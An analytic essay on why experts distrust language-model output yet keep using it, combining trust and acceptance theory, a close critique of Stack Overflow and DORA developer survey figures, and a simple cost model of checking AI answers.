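# Why experts can distrust language-model output and still find it useful

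## What do trust, reliance and usefulness mean here?

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that write text in reply to a request. Doctors, engineers, programmers and other professionals use them to draft letters, summarise documents and write code. Many also tell researchers that they do not trust what the assistants write. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what "trust", "use" and "useful" mean. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have studied these concepts for decades, mostly in work on other machines or on subjects that do not involve machines.

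DNV, a company that certifies ships, runs a help desk where technical experts answer questions from ship managers. Early in 2024 it added a button that produces a draft reply. Bach, Babic and colleagues (2024) studied the trial in *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* and summed up the experts' attitude as "skeptical but curious". Suppose one of those experts opens a case about a ship with a broken radar. The draft is courteous and well organised, but it includes the false claim that the ship needs no prior approval from its flag state, the country where it is registered. The claim was true of a similar ship last year. The expert tells a colleague that nobody can trust these drafts and writes the reply from scratch, but presses the button again for a new case the next morning.

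The scene is invented but plausible. DNV made the function optional, and experts can ask for as many drafts of a reply as they like. Of 7,061 cases from May and June 2024 with both a draft and a sent reply, 4,647 had more than one draft.

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and it composes an answer piece by piece from such predictions. DNV's system converts a new question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and uses it to find the three most similar cases among 600,000 past ones. It then passes those cases and the question to the model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that has long since been superseded. The draft therefore resembles experts' actual replies, but no step checks it against the rules for the particular ship, and the system leaves out any attached documents.

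A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so they read just as well. A model's fluent statement that is false or has no source is called a hallucination. An omission can be even harder to notice, because there is no sentence to doubt. An answer's wording can also suggest evidence that the reader never sees. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from an assistant. The answers invoked research, reports, experts or another authority in 31.9% of cases and contained a written web address in 1.33%. The gap is very large, though saved conversations may not preserve every source that users saw. Biswas and Lin also mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted rulings that an AI system had made up.

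### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most research on trust in AI borrows its vocabulary from the study of autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and could come to harm. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether a person relies on the system, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

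Another common definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper that sets out a simple model of trust in AI, connects the two definitions through risk. A person weighs their attitude against the risk they perceive and forms an intention. The DNV expert could have the same opinion of the drafts in both cases and still use them for a note about a surveyor's visit but not for a ruling on a certificate.

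Ordinary users have their own definitions, and some are much stricter. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 papers on trust in language models for software engineering and found that only five defined the word, four of them using Lee and See's definition. They also asked 25 people who use the models for programming, many of them students, what trust meant to them. Most spoke of correct code. For one, trust meant putting generated code into a review packet without feeling any need to verify it first. Someone who uses the word that way can say "I don't trust it", meaning roughly "I check it", and consistently use the tool every day.

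The philosopher Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. In her example, customers with nowhere else to go keep buying from a shop where someone has poisoned the food, though with suspicion and anxiety. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. On her account, trust also involves depending on another's good will. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on any good will towards them.

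The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* records the objections to the good-will account that people trust strangers without presuming good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Most philosophers still agree that trust is reliance plus some extra element. If Baier is right that this element is good will, and if a language model has none, then no expert can properly trust one, and "I don't trust it" would be true even of an assistant that never made a mistake. Lee and See's definition doesn't require good will, so an autopilot can be trusted in their sense.

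The philosophers' distinction draws attention to what an expert relies on the draft for, which the engineering definition does not emphasize. An expert who pastes the draft into the reply relies on it being correct, while one who checks each rule in it relies only on it being a decent place to start. Lee and See allow for this, noting that reliance comes in degrees and that trust can be specific to one function of a system. The DNV expert may fully trust the draft's English but not its account of the regulations at all, and a survey question about trust in "AI" will combine both into one answer.

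### Perceived usefulness

People may keep using something they distrust because they think it helps them do their job. A long line of research gives this reason for why people take up new software. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) developed the scales behind the technology acceptance model. It defines perceived usefulness as the degree to which a person believes that a particular system would improve their job performance. It measures this with six statements, including that the system would let the person finish tasks more quickly and would raise their productivity. In two studies with 152 users of four programs, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use it later (1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlations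 for perceived ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59.

Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight such models and merged them into one, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. It has four main determinants:

- performance expectancy, the belief that the system will bring gains in job performance, which absorbs Davis's perceived usefulness
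- effort expectancy, or how easy the system is to use
- social influence, or whether people who matter to the user think they should use it
- facilitating conditions, such as technical support

The theory accounted for about 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. Performance expectancy was the strongest predictor, and its effect lasted. Where use was voluntary, the weight of ease of use in Davis's model fell from 0.22 just after training to almost nothing at the later measurements, while the weight of usefulness rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

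Trust is not on the list. Venkatesh and colleagues considered people's general attitude towards using a technology, meaning whether they liked or enjoyed it, and concluded that it had no direct effect once the model included expected performance and effort. These theories therefore predict that the DNV expert who expects some gain from the drafts will keep generating them, whatever the expert says to colleagues.

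This explains less than it seems to, because liking a program is different from expecting it to be right, and an expert who expects frequent errors should also expect a smaller gain. Trust may well affect use through perceived usefulness, and how strongly will depend on how easily the expert can find the errors. Perceived usefulness is also a belief, and people can be wrong about what helps them. Bach and colleagues took several items for their DNV questionnaire from these two traditions. They asked whether the drafts were accurate, whether they increased productivity, and whether the expert meant to keep using them over the next twelve months. The only question that used the word "trust" was about customers' trust in DNV.

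### Misuse, disuse and the four outcomes

People can use a system badly by relying on it too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these failures names that are still used. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a system that could have helped, and it commonly follows repeated false alarms. They also described abuse, in which managers and designers automate a job without regard to the people left doing it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit these might have brought.

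Lee and See attributed both failures partly to a mismatch between trust and what the system can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short of them. They used the term "resolution" for how precisely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who feels the same mild doubt about every answer, easy or hard, has poor resolution even if the doubt is about right on average.

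Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard, since it applies to each output separately. The output is right or wrong, and the expert accepts or rejects it. With the radar draft the possibilities look like this:

| | The expert accepts the draft | The expert rejects the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **The draft is right** | Appropriate reliance: a correct reply goes out | Under-reliance: the expert rewrites a reply that was fine |
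| **The draft is wrong** | Over-reliance: the ship gets wrong advice | Appropriate reliance: the expert catches the error |

Calibrated trust does not guarantee good results by this measure. Suppose 80 drafts in 100 are right and the expert knows this rate. If the expert accepts them all, 80 outcomes are appropriate and 20 are over-reliance. If the expert instead rejects 20 drafts at random, on average 16 of the rejected drafts were right, 16 wrong ones are still accepted, and the number of appropriate outcomes drops to 68. Doubt helps only if it falls on wrong drafts more often than chance. The count also weights all errors equally, but for a shipowner, one wrong ruling on a certificate may do more harm than a week of needless rewriting. The scheme also fits single statements better than entire replies, because experts seldom accept or reject a draft whole. They may keep two paragraphs and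 change the third.

### Two readings of low trust

Trust and reliance usually go together. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the public, found that use was the strongest predictor of trust in what the models write, though a survey cannot show which comes first. But a person can have one without the other. An expert at DNV may trust the drafted replies highly but rely on them little, because the tool works only for a customer's first message and most of that expert's day goes on long exchanges. A colleague who believes none of the drafts may still rely on them heavily, starting every reply from one and correcting it line by line.

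Early experiments suggest that trust in a model can fall without a matching fall in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the claims in a model's answers about scholarly papers beside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary interface, a medium-sized drop, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change, so it is weak evidence that reliance stayed the same. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 500 participants about health information. Detailed warnings about the risks of language models lowered trust more than a generic disclaimer did, by about as much as the drop in *PaperTrail*, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model.

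An expert's low trust can be seen as a barrier. On this view, distrust leads to disuse, people throw away good answers, and the remedy is to raise their trust. Khati and colleagues warn of benefits lost in this way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found people who avoid language models altogether and cite the quality of the answers, but only five participants (3%) were non-users of any kind, and some of them had other reasons, such as wanting to do their own thinking. It is hard to explain the habits of sceptical users from so few people whoаvoid the models.

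On the other reading, low trust is part of using the tool well. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes 15 researchers who talked through their work as they did it. Eleven repeatedly had to re-establish their trust by checking, and ten used the AI only for low-stakes tasks. In *From keywords to semantics* (2025), people searching for research data also double-checked whatever a model found, and they used it mainly to confirm results from other tools. If people check because they doubt the output, a campaign to raise trust could do harm. However, these accounts come from small groups, and knowing that people check doesn't tell us how many errors they catch.

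If low trust is a barrier to good use, doubtful experts should reject a lot of correct output. If it is part of good use, most of the output they reject should be wrong. Both predictions assume that doubt changes what experts do, which it may not. For example, an expert can say in a survey that a model's drafts are unreliable and still send them out without reading them.

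## How wide is the gap between trust and use, and how much of it comes from the survey question?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys software developers every year. Its 2025 survey ran from May 29 to June 23 and drew 49,009 responses. *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools in their development work or planned to, and 47.1% used them every day. But 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, 33% trusted it, and only 3% trusted it highly. When asked about problems with the tools, 66% cited solutions that are almost right.

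DORA, a Google research programme that studies how software teams work, got similar results a few weeks later. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between June 13 and July 21, 2025. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 90% of them used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. But Salva (2025), who manages products at Google, reports in *How are developers using AI?* that only 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all". Salva calls this contrast between use and trust a "trust paradox".

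In a survey of 146 physicians in Oman, 89.8% expected language models to improve their work, but only 39.7% were confident in integrating the outputs. The gap between these figures isn't quite one between use and trust. Physicians who expect an improvement may not be using the models yet, and those who think the model is usually right may still lack confidence because nobody has trained them to work with it or because their hospital has no rules for it. With so few respondents, the 39.7% would be uncertain by about eight points either way even if the physicians were a random sample.

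In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 512 researchers who write their own programs rated their confidence in generative AI from 1 to 5. The ratings had no relation to how long they had been programming (the correlation was -0.01). Experience does seem to matter among professional developers, since the most experienced typically show the highest rate of distrust, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*. The results may not conflict, because a question about confidence in a technology differs from one about distrust of its answers.

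Figures like 84% and 46% describe a whole sample, so they don't show directly how many people both use AI and distrust it, but they do set a minimum. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers who used AI tools in 2025, not counting those who only planned to, at 79%. If 79 developers in 100 use the tools and 46 of the same 100 distrust their accuracy, at least 25 must do both. Beyond that minimum, the size of the gap depends a lot on the survey question.

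### Why the 2025 trust figure is 29%, 31% or 33%

Stack Overflow has published three different figures for how many developers trusted AI in 2025. The easiest to explain, 33%, combines the 3% who highly trusted the accuracy of AI tools with the much larger share who somewhat trusted it.

The 29% comes from a Stack Overflow blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which says trust fell to that level from "40% in previous years". In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 40.3% somewhat trusted the accuracy of the output and another 2.7% highly trusted it, so the 40% matches the "somewhat trust" answer alone. In 2025, subtracting the 3% who highly trusted the output from the 33% who trusted it at all leaves about 30%, and rounding can account for the last point. The blog post's trust figure therefore most likely leaves out the people who trusted AI most.

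The 31% appears in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) as the previous year's level of trust. Someone may have copied the wrong number, though that is a guess. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 31% was the share of developers who *distrusted* AI accuracy, and *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) repeated that figure when it reported that distrust had risen to 46%. The trust figure to use for 2025 is 33%, and the matching figure for 2024 is 43%.

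Even a drop from 43% to 33% overstates how much users changed their minds, because the two years' figures seem to cover different people. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the number who currently used AI tools (61.8% of 60,907, or about 37,600), so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only users.

The 2025 figure must also include non-users. Daily users made up 47.1% of respondents, and Stack Overflow reports that 49% of them trusted AI. Weekly users made up 17.7%, and 30% of them trusted it. So about 28 of every 100 respondents were daily or weekly users who trusted AI. If only the 79 in every 100 who used AI had answered the question, at least 36% would have said they trusted it, more than the 33% that Stack Overflow reported.

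The same arithmetic gives a rough range for users alone. At least 36% of them trusted AI in 2025, and at most 42%, if no non-users trusted it. The fall from 43% is therefore between one and seven points. Developers who used AI probably did become less trusting, but by less than the headline suggests. The "all time low" also covers only a short period, since the survey had been asking about AI tools since 2023.

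A change in answer options can also produce an apparent decline. The share of people learning to code who thought AI tools handled complex tasks well fell from 41.5% in 2024 to 33.7% in 2025, which Stack Overflow treats as a sign of growing caution. But the 2025 question added an option for people who avoided AI for complex tasks or didn't know, and 18.6% chose it. Without them, the 2025 share is 41.4%, almost the same as in 2024.

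The figures for use have a similar problem. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2025 survey began asking how often people used the tools. Earlier surveys asked a yes-or-no question. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month might well have answered "no" in 2024 and "monthly or infrequently" in 2025. Some of the growth from 62% to 79% may therefore come from occasional users whom the earlier question missed.

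### The jump to 87% in 2026

In 2026 Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI's output, which it called a huge increase on the year before. The survey drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust. In shortened form, their answers were:

| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI where the output is easy to check | 48.0% | 6,872 |
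| Trusts AI for many tasks, though not for important decisions | 16.3% | 2,329 |
| Trusts AI only where little is at risk | 16.3% | 2,326 |
| Doesn't trust AI for most tasks | 12.3% | 1,754 |
| Trusts AI for many tasks, important decisions included | 6.6% | 949 |
| Unsure, or doesn't use AI | 0.5% | 74 |

The 87% is the sum of the four questionnaire answers that began with "I trust it". Earlier surveys asked how much people trusted the *accuracy* of the output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with a neutral answer in the middle. The new question leaves out the word "accuracy" and offers no neutral answer and only one that expresses distrust. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 because it often makes mistakes could choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

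That most popular answer also describes a strange kind of trust, because Lee and See tie trust to uncertainty, and someone who can easily check a model's output doesn't stay uncertain for long. For many of these 6,872 people, "I trust it when I can easily verify" may mean "I use it and check it", which other developers would call not trusting it.

The options also overlap. A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks and only when the output is easy to verify has to choose one answer. In its summary, Stack Overflow describes the 48% as people who trust AI only for tasks that are both low-risk and easy to verify, but the answer they picked doesn't mention risk.

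In this table, about 87% of developers trust AI under at least some condition, about 23% trust it for many tasks, whether or not those include important decisions, and 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. All three figures are correct, so someone could argue that developers love AI or that they reject it by choosing which one to report.

Stack Overflow also asks how favourable people are towards AI tools, and those answers can be compared with the previous year's. Favourable views went from about 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, and unfavourable ones from about 20% to just over 21%. It would be odd for trust to have almost tripled while general opinion of the tools hardly changed. Developers may have learned to use AI better, as Stack Overflow suggests, but nearly all of the jump must come from the new trust question.

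Wording can matter this much even within a single survey. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, about 30% of those who answered the question about accuracy said they distrusted AI output. Stack Overflow also asked what challenges respondents' companies or teams faced in using AI, and 66.2% ticked lack of trust in the output or answers. Respondents could tick that box without distrusting AI output in general, and they may also have been thinking of their colleagues.

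Sometimes the meaning of a survey answer changes when the results are reported. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey asked developers when they would still ask another person for help in a future where AI can do most coding tasks. Three quarters chose "When I don't trust AI's answers". In its press release, Stack Overflow wrote that three quarters of users "said they don't trust AI answers". But a developer who trusts nearly every AI answer could have chosen the same option, because they might still ask a colleague about the rare one that looks wrong.

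### Using the same cut-off for trust and reliance

DORA's results allow a cleaner comparison because DORA asked about trust and reliance on nearly the same scale. The trust question in its *Survey Questions* (2025) was "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work?", and the possible answers were "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal". The reliance question asked how much people had relied on AI at work, with "a moderate amount" in place of "somewhat". Both questions covered the last three months.

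TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research* gives the full answers for reliance: 8% relied on AI a great deal, 20% a lot, 37% a moderate amount, 30% a little and 5% not at all. Salva's figures for trust leave 46% for "somewhat". Counting the answers in the same way for both questions gives this:

| Answers counted | Rely on AI | Trust the quality of its output |
|---|---|---|
| "A lot" or more | 28% | 24% |
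| "A moderate amount" or "somewhat", or more | 65% | 70% |
| "A little" or more | 95% | 93% |

The gap almost disappears when trust and use are counted the same way. The paradox comes mainly from comparing the 90% who use AI at all with the 24% who trust it a lot. In DORA's executive summary, 95% of respondents rely on AI, which includes everyone who relied on it even a little. By the same standard, 93% trust it. (The 95% is higher than the 90% who use AI at work, so it presumably refers to users only.) The figure of over 80% for productivity is similarly broad, because it includes people who chose "slightly increased", the smallest of three degrees of improvement on DORA's scale.

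These figures don't prove that people rely on AI exactly as much as they trust it. The 28% and the 24% may be quite different people, and the totals don't show how many rely on AI a great deal while trusting it only a little. "Somewhat" is also a vague measure of trust. But most developers report moderate reliance and moderate trust, so these figures alone don't support the claim that developers rely heavily on something they don't believe in.

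DORA's scale also has no option for distrust. Its lowest answer, "not at all", means an absence of trust, and 7% chose it. Stack Overflow's 2025 scale included active distrust, and 46% reported it. The surveys took place within weeks of each other. Their samples differ, but a developer who finds one AI answer in five wrong could reasonably choose "somewhat distrust" for Stack Overflow and "a little" or even "somewhat" for DORA.

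DORA's results are even harder to compare across years. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that 30% of respondents had little or no trust in 2025, down from 39.2% in 2024, and that 70% had at least some trust, down from 87.9%. The 2024 figures add up to 127%, so some respondents must have been counted in both groups, probably those who answered "a little". Because of this overlap, the figures can't show whether trust rose or fell.

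### Low average trust and the link between trust and use

Developers' trust in AI is low on average, but higher trust still seems to go with more frequent use. In the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey of almost 900 people in February 2026, 47% of weekly users gave lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users.

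Trust and willingness to adopt AI are also linked among health professionals. A study from JMIR, a publisher of digital medicine journals, found an odds ratio of 3.78 between the two. The odds are the number of willing people divided by the number of unwilling ones. If half of a less trusting group were willing, odds 3.78 times as high would mean that about 79% of a more trusting group were willing.

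Both claims can be true because a correlation between trust and use doesn't determine the average level of trust. Daily users were much more likely than weekly users to trust AI, but only about half of them did. Daily users who didn't say they trusted AI made up about 24% of all respondents, slightly more than the daily users who did. Some of them were neutral, but they are the people this puzzle is about.

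The link between trust and use doesn't show that trust causes use, though it may, as Lee and See's model predicts. Use may also build trust, as people learn which requests go well and stop making the ones that don't. Or people who had bad results may have given up, which would partly explain why the remaining daily users are more trusting.

The kind of work someone does could also affect both trust and use. When Stack Overflow asked about team challenges in 2024, 63.3% of respondents to the question chose AI tools' lack of context about their code. A developer maintaining a bank's 30-year-old payment system needs a tool to have far more of that context than someone writing an ordinary web page does, and will probably get worse answers, trust them less and ask for fewer. Trust and use would then go together even if neither affected the other. Employers also make some people use AI whatever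 they think of it, and DORA's questionnaire asks how far respondents feel that using it is mandatory.

A person's general opinion of AI can also affect every answer when one questionnaire asks about both trust and plans. Willingness to adopt, the outcome in the JMIR study, is particularly prone to this because it records what people expect to do. Someone who likes the idea of AI will tend to report both high trust in it and plans to use it.

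The link between trust and use across people also doesn't tell us how average trust will change over time. Between 2024 and 2025, more developers used AI and a smaller share trusted it. Suppose that 60 developers in 100 use AI in the first year and 26 of them trust it, which is 43%. The next year 20 more start, perhaps because their employers insist, and only 4 of these trust it. Now 30 of the 80 users trust AI, or 38%. Average trust among users has fallen although nobody has changed their mind, because the most reluctant people started last. These numbers are invented, but 38% is within the range for users in 2025.

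Following the same people for a year or two would help separate these explanations. An employer could also give randomly chosen staff early access and see whether they came to trust the tool more than the others did. A yearly survey of whoever responds doesn't track the same people over time or control who gets access first.

### What else a trust question measures

Distrust rose in the year to mid-2025, even though the models became much better at programming. Researchers often read answers about trust as estimates of accuracy, but if they were only that, trust should have risen. Some of the rise in distrust comes from including non-users. People may also have started giving the models harder work, so that better models still failed about as often. Some of the rise may have little to do with accuracy.

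Accountability is one such influence. A developer who approves a change has to explain it if it brings down a payment system, and a doctor is responsible for a prescription no matter who drafted it. Either may believe that the model is right 99 times in 100 and still refuse to say they trust it, because they would have to defend the one error. This may partly explain why so few developers in 2026 chose the answer that included important work decisions. That choice depends on the stakes as well as accuracy, so the others who trusted AI for "many tasks" may have considered it just as accurate.

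Professional norms probably also lower the trust that programmers report. Programmers routinely review one another's code, and an engineer who claims to trust anything completely can sound careless. DORA's report praises "healthy skepticism" and describes a "trust but verify" approach as a sign of mature adoption. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that "100% trust in AI would be wrong". Respondents who have absorbed this advice may give the answer they think a good engineer should give. If so, some of the low trust they report reflects these norms and is weak evidence of how closely they read the output.

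Respondents may also base their trust rating on the worst answer they remember. Someone who asks an assistant 20 questions a day and gets 98% correct answers will see about two wrong ones in a working week. If one of them wastes an afternoon, that person will probably think of it when answering a survey question about trust. DORA's question covers three months and doesn't specify whether respondents should consider a typical answer or the worst one.

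Developers also have concerns that greater accuracy would not remove. When Stack Overflow asked in 2025 why they would still turn to another person, 61.7% cited ethical or security concerns about code and 61.3% wanted to understand their code fully. Among users of AI agents (programs that carry out multistep tasks on their own), 87% were concerned about accuracy and 81% about security and data privacy. The word "trust" can cover all these concerns, especially in the 2026 question, which no longer refers to accuracy.

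A survey could measure expected accuracy more directly by asking, for example, how many of the model's last 20 answers a person thinks contained a serious error. Researchers could then compare the estimate with the answers themselves to see whether an expert's trust is well calibrated, which they can't do with a response like "somewhat distrust".

### Who answers these surveys

Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, so the people most involved with the site are the most likely to take part. That is a problem for a survey about AI, because AI is changing who visits. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% now come less often with simple questions, while 16% come more often to check the sources of AI answers. Developers who are happy with a chatbot's answers have less reason to visit, and so less chance of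 seeing the survey, than those who want to check them.

The sample has also shrunk, from about 65,400 responses in 2024 to 49,009 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Only 14,304 of the 2026 respondents, fewer than half, have a recorded answer to the trust question. Random error is tiny at that size, but a large sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative mix of people. If sceptics are more likely to stay with the site or to finish a long questionnaire, the survey will exaggerate distrust.

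The organisations that run these surveys also have products to sell. Stack Overflow licenses its archive of human answers to AI companies, and its chief executive used the 2025 results to promote the company as a "trusted human intelligence layer". Google sells AI models and coding tools, and its account of the DORA survey begins with adoption and productivity. These interests help to explain why Stack Overflow's press release is about record distrust and Google's is about a technology that nearly everyone finds useful, even though the underlying answers look fairly similar. They are no reason to think that either company changed any numbers.

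Some researchers refuse to combine such surveys. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) presents its results beside Stack Overflow's but avoids a direct comparison because the questions differ and either sample may be skewed. Both surveys found that daily use is common and that hallucinations are the biggest challenge with AI agents, but Stack Overflow's respondents were much more worried about security and data privacy than the German ones.

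Trust also varies widely by country. Of the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, India had the highest share of developers who trusted AI tools highly or somewhat, at 56%, compared with 28% in the United States, 23% in the United Kingdom and 22% in Germany. The difference between India and Germany is more than three times the drop in the worldwide figure from 2024 to 2025. If a tenth of the sample had been Indian developers instead of German ones, the worldwide figure would have been more than three points higher.

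## How can an answer that is not trusted still save time?

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% of developers said they trust AI where its output is easy to check. Such a developer can use an assistant every day while expecting many of its answers to be wrong. Whether that makes sense depends on how long it takes to ask, check the answer and correct a wrong one. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how these times combine.

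Suppose an engineer has a calculation to do that takes 60 minutes by hand. Call this time H. With an AI assistant, the engineer spends G minutes writing the request and reading the reply, then V minutes finding out whether the reply is right. V is the verification cost. The reply is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the engineer discards it and spends R minutes producing a replacement. If the check catches every error, the AI route takes on average

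G + V + (1 − p)R

minutes, and it saves time if this is less than H.

Let G be 5 minutes and p be 0.6, so the assistant gets four calculations in ten wrong. Let R be 60 minutes, because the engineer has to start again from nothing. The result then depends on V:

| | Quick check | Slow check |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and reading (G) | 5 min | 5 min |
| Checking (V) | 10 min | 50 min |
| Replacing wrong replies, on average | 24 min | 24 min |
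| **Total for the AI route** | **39 min** | **79 min** |
| Compared with 60 minutes by hand | saves 21 min | loses 19 min |
| Reliability needed to break even | 25% | 92% |

Few engineers would say they trust a tool that is wrong 40% of the time, but it still saves them 21 minutes per calculation if they can check the answer in 10 minutes. If the check takes 50 minutes, the same tool wastes their time.

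Solving the formula for p gives the last row, a break-even reliability of 1 − (H − G − V)/R. When a replacement takes as long as doing the job by hand, this simplifies to (G + V)/H, the time spent asking and checking divided by the time the job takes by hand. An expert's trust in an answer concerns p, but the answer's usefulness depends just as much on V. Two engineers who agree that an assistant is wrong 40% of the time can both be right to disagree about whether it is worth using, if only one of them has a quick way to test the answer.

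The saving also depends on R, the time needed to fix a wrong draft. If an expert can fix one in 20 minutes, the job takes 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 minutes even when every draft is wrong, which is still less than the 60 minutes it takes without the assistant. If fixing a wrong draft takes 90 minutes, longer than the original job, the assistant has to be right more than half the time to save any time, even with the quick check.

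In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used the same formula with real figures. On 220 tasks, professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and expert graders took 109 minutes to assess an output. The graders preferred GPT-5's output to the human professional's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each output once and redoes the ones that aren't preferred from scratch, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose output was preferred 12.5% of the time, the work slows to 0.87 times the speed without AI. The expert breaks even when the model's output is preferred about 28% of the time, so a model that loses most comparisons can still save time.

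These figures probably understate the gain, because many of the losing outputs were good enough to use. Better models also win more often. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even a model that never failed would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast.

### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people accept wrong AI answers partly because checking them takes too much effort. They tested this in five studies, in which 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route through the maze, which ran through a wall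 when the AI was wrong.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which took a lot of effort to solve by hand. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was harder to follow, and people given written routes accepted more wrong answers than those who saw highlights. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

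These changes correspond roughly to H, V and the consequences of a mistake. The researchers also tried to keep trust out of the results, for example by not telling participants how accurate the AI was. The studies are therefore good evidence that reliance can change with the effort of checking even if trust doesn't. They are weaker evidence about experts, since mazes need no training and every wrong route had a visible flaw, while a false sentence about a ship's flag state has no flaw that is as easy to spot.

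Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, used the same idea to explain why AI explanations often fail to help. They listed 29 experimental tasks in which an AI gave advice with an explanation. In the five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available, so the pattern may look neater than it is.

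Their examples help explain what makes an answer easy to check. If an assistant says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a reliable biography, a reader can confirm it at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some cheerful phrases, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the last line may say that the film was terrible. Sometimes only one kind of answer is easy to check. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the reader wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a correct route to one hardly helps, because the reader must still find the other two.

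Checking times also differ in professional work. A programmer can run a function against existing tests in seconds, while an engineer checking whether a list of hazards is complete may have to draw up the list again. Biswas and Lin found that assistants seldom give a web address for their claims, so V will often include a search for the source.

### When the check misses errors

Real checks miss things. Suppose a check catches a share d of the wrong answers, and each one it misses causes a loss L, which includes the work of putting things right later. L is in minutes, like everything else. With a check, the AI route costs G + V + (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L] on average. Without one, it costs G + (1 − p)L. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays if

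V < (1 − p)d(L − R).

Here (1 − p)d is the chance that the check finds an error, and L − R is the time the expert saves by finding it now. Suppose d is 0.9, L is 1,000 minutes (about two working days) and R is still 60. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, checking an answer saves an average of 338 minutes, before subtracting the time the check takes, so a ten-minute check is well worth doing. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the average saving is only 8.5 minutes, and an expert who still spends ten minutes checking each answer loses about 1.5 minutes per answer.

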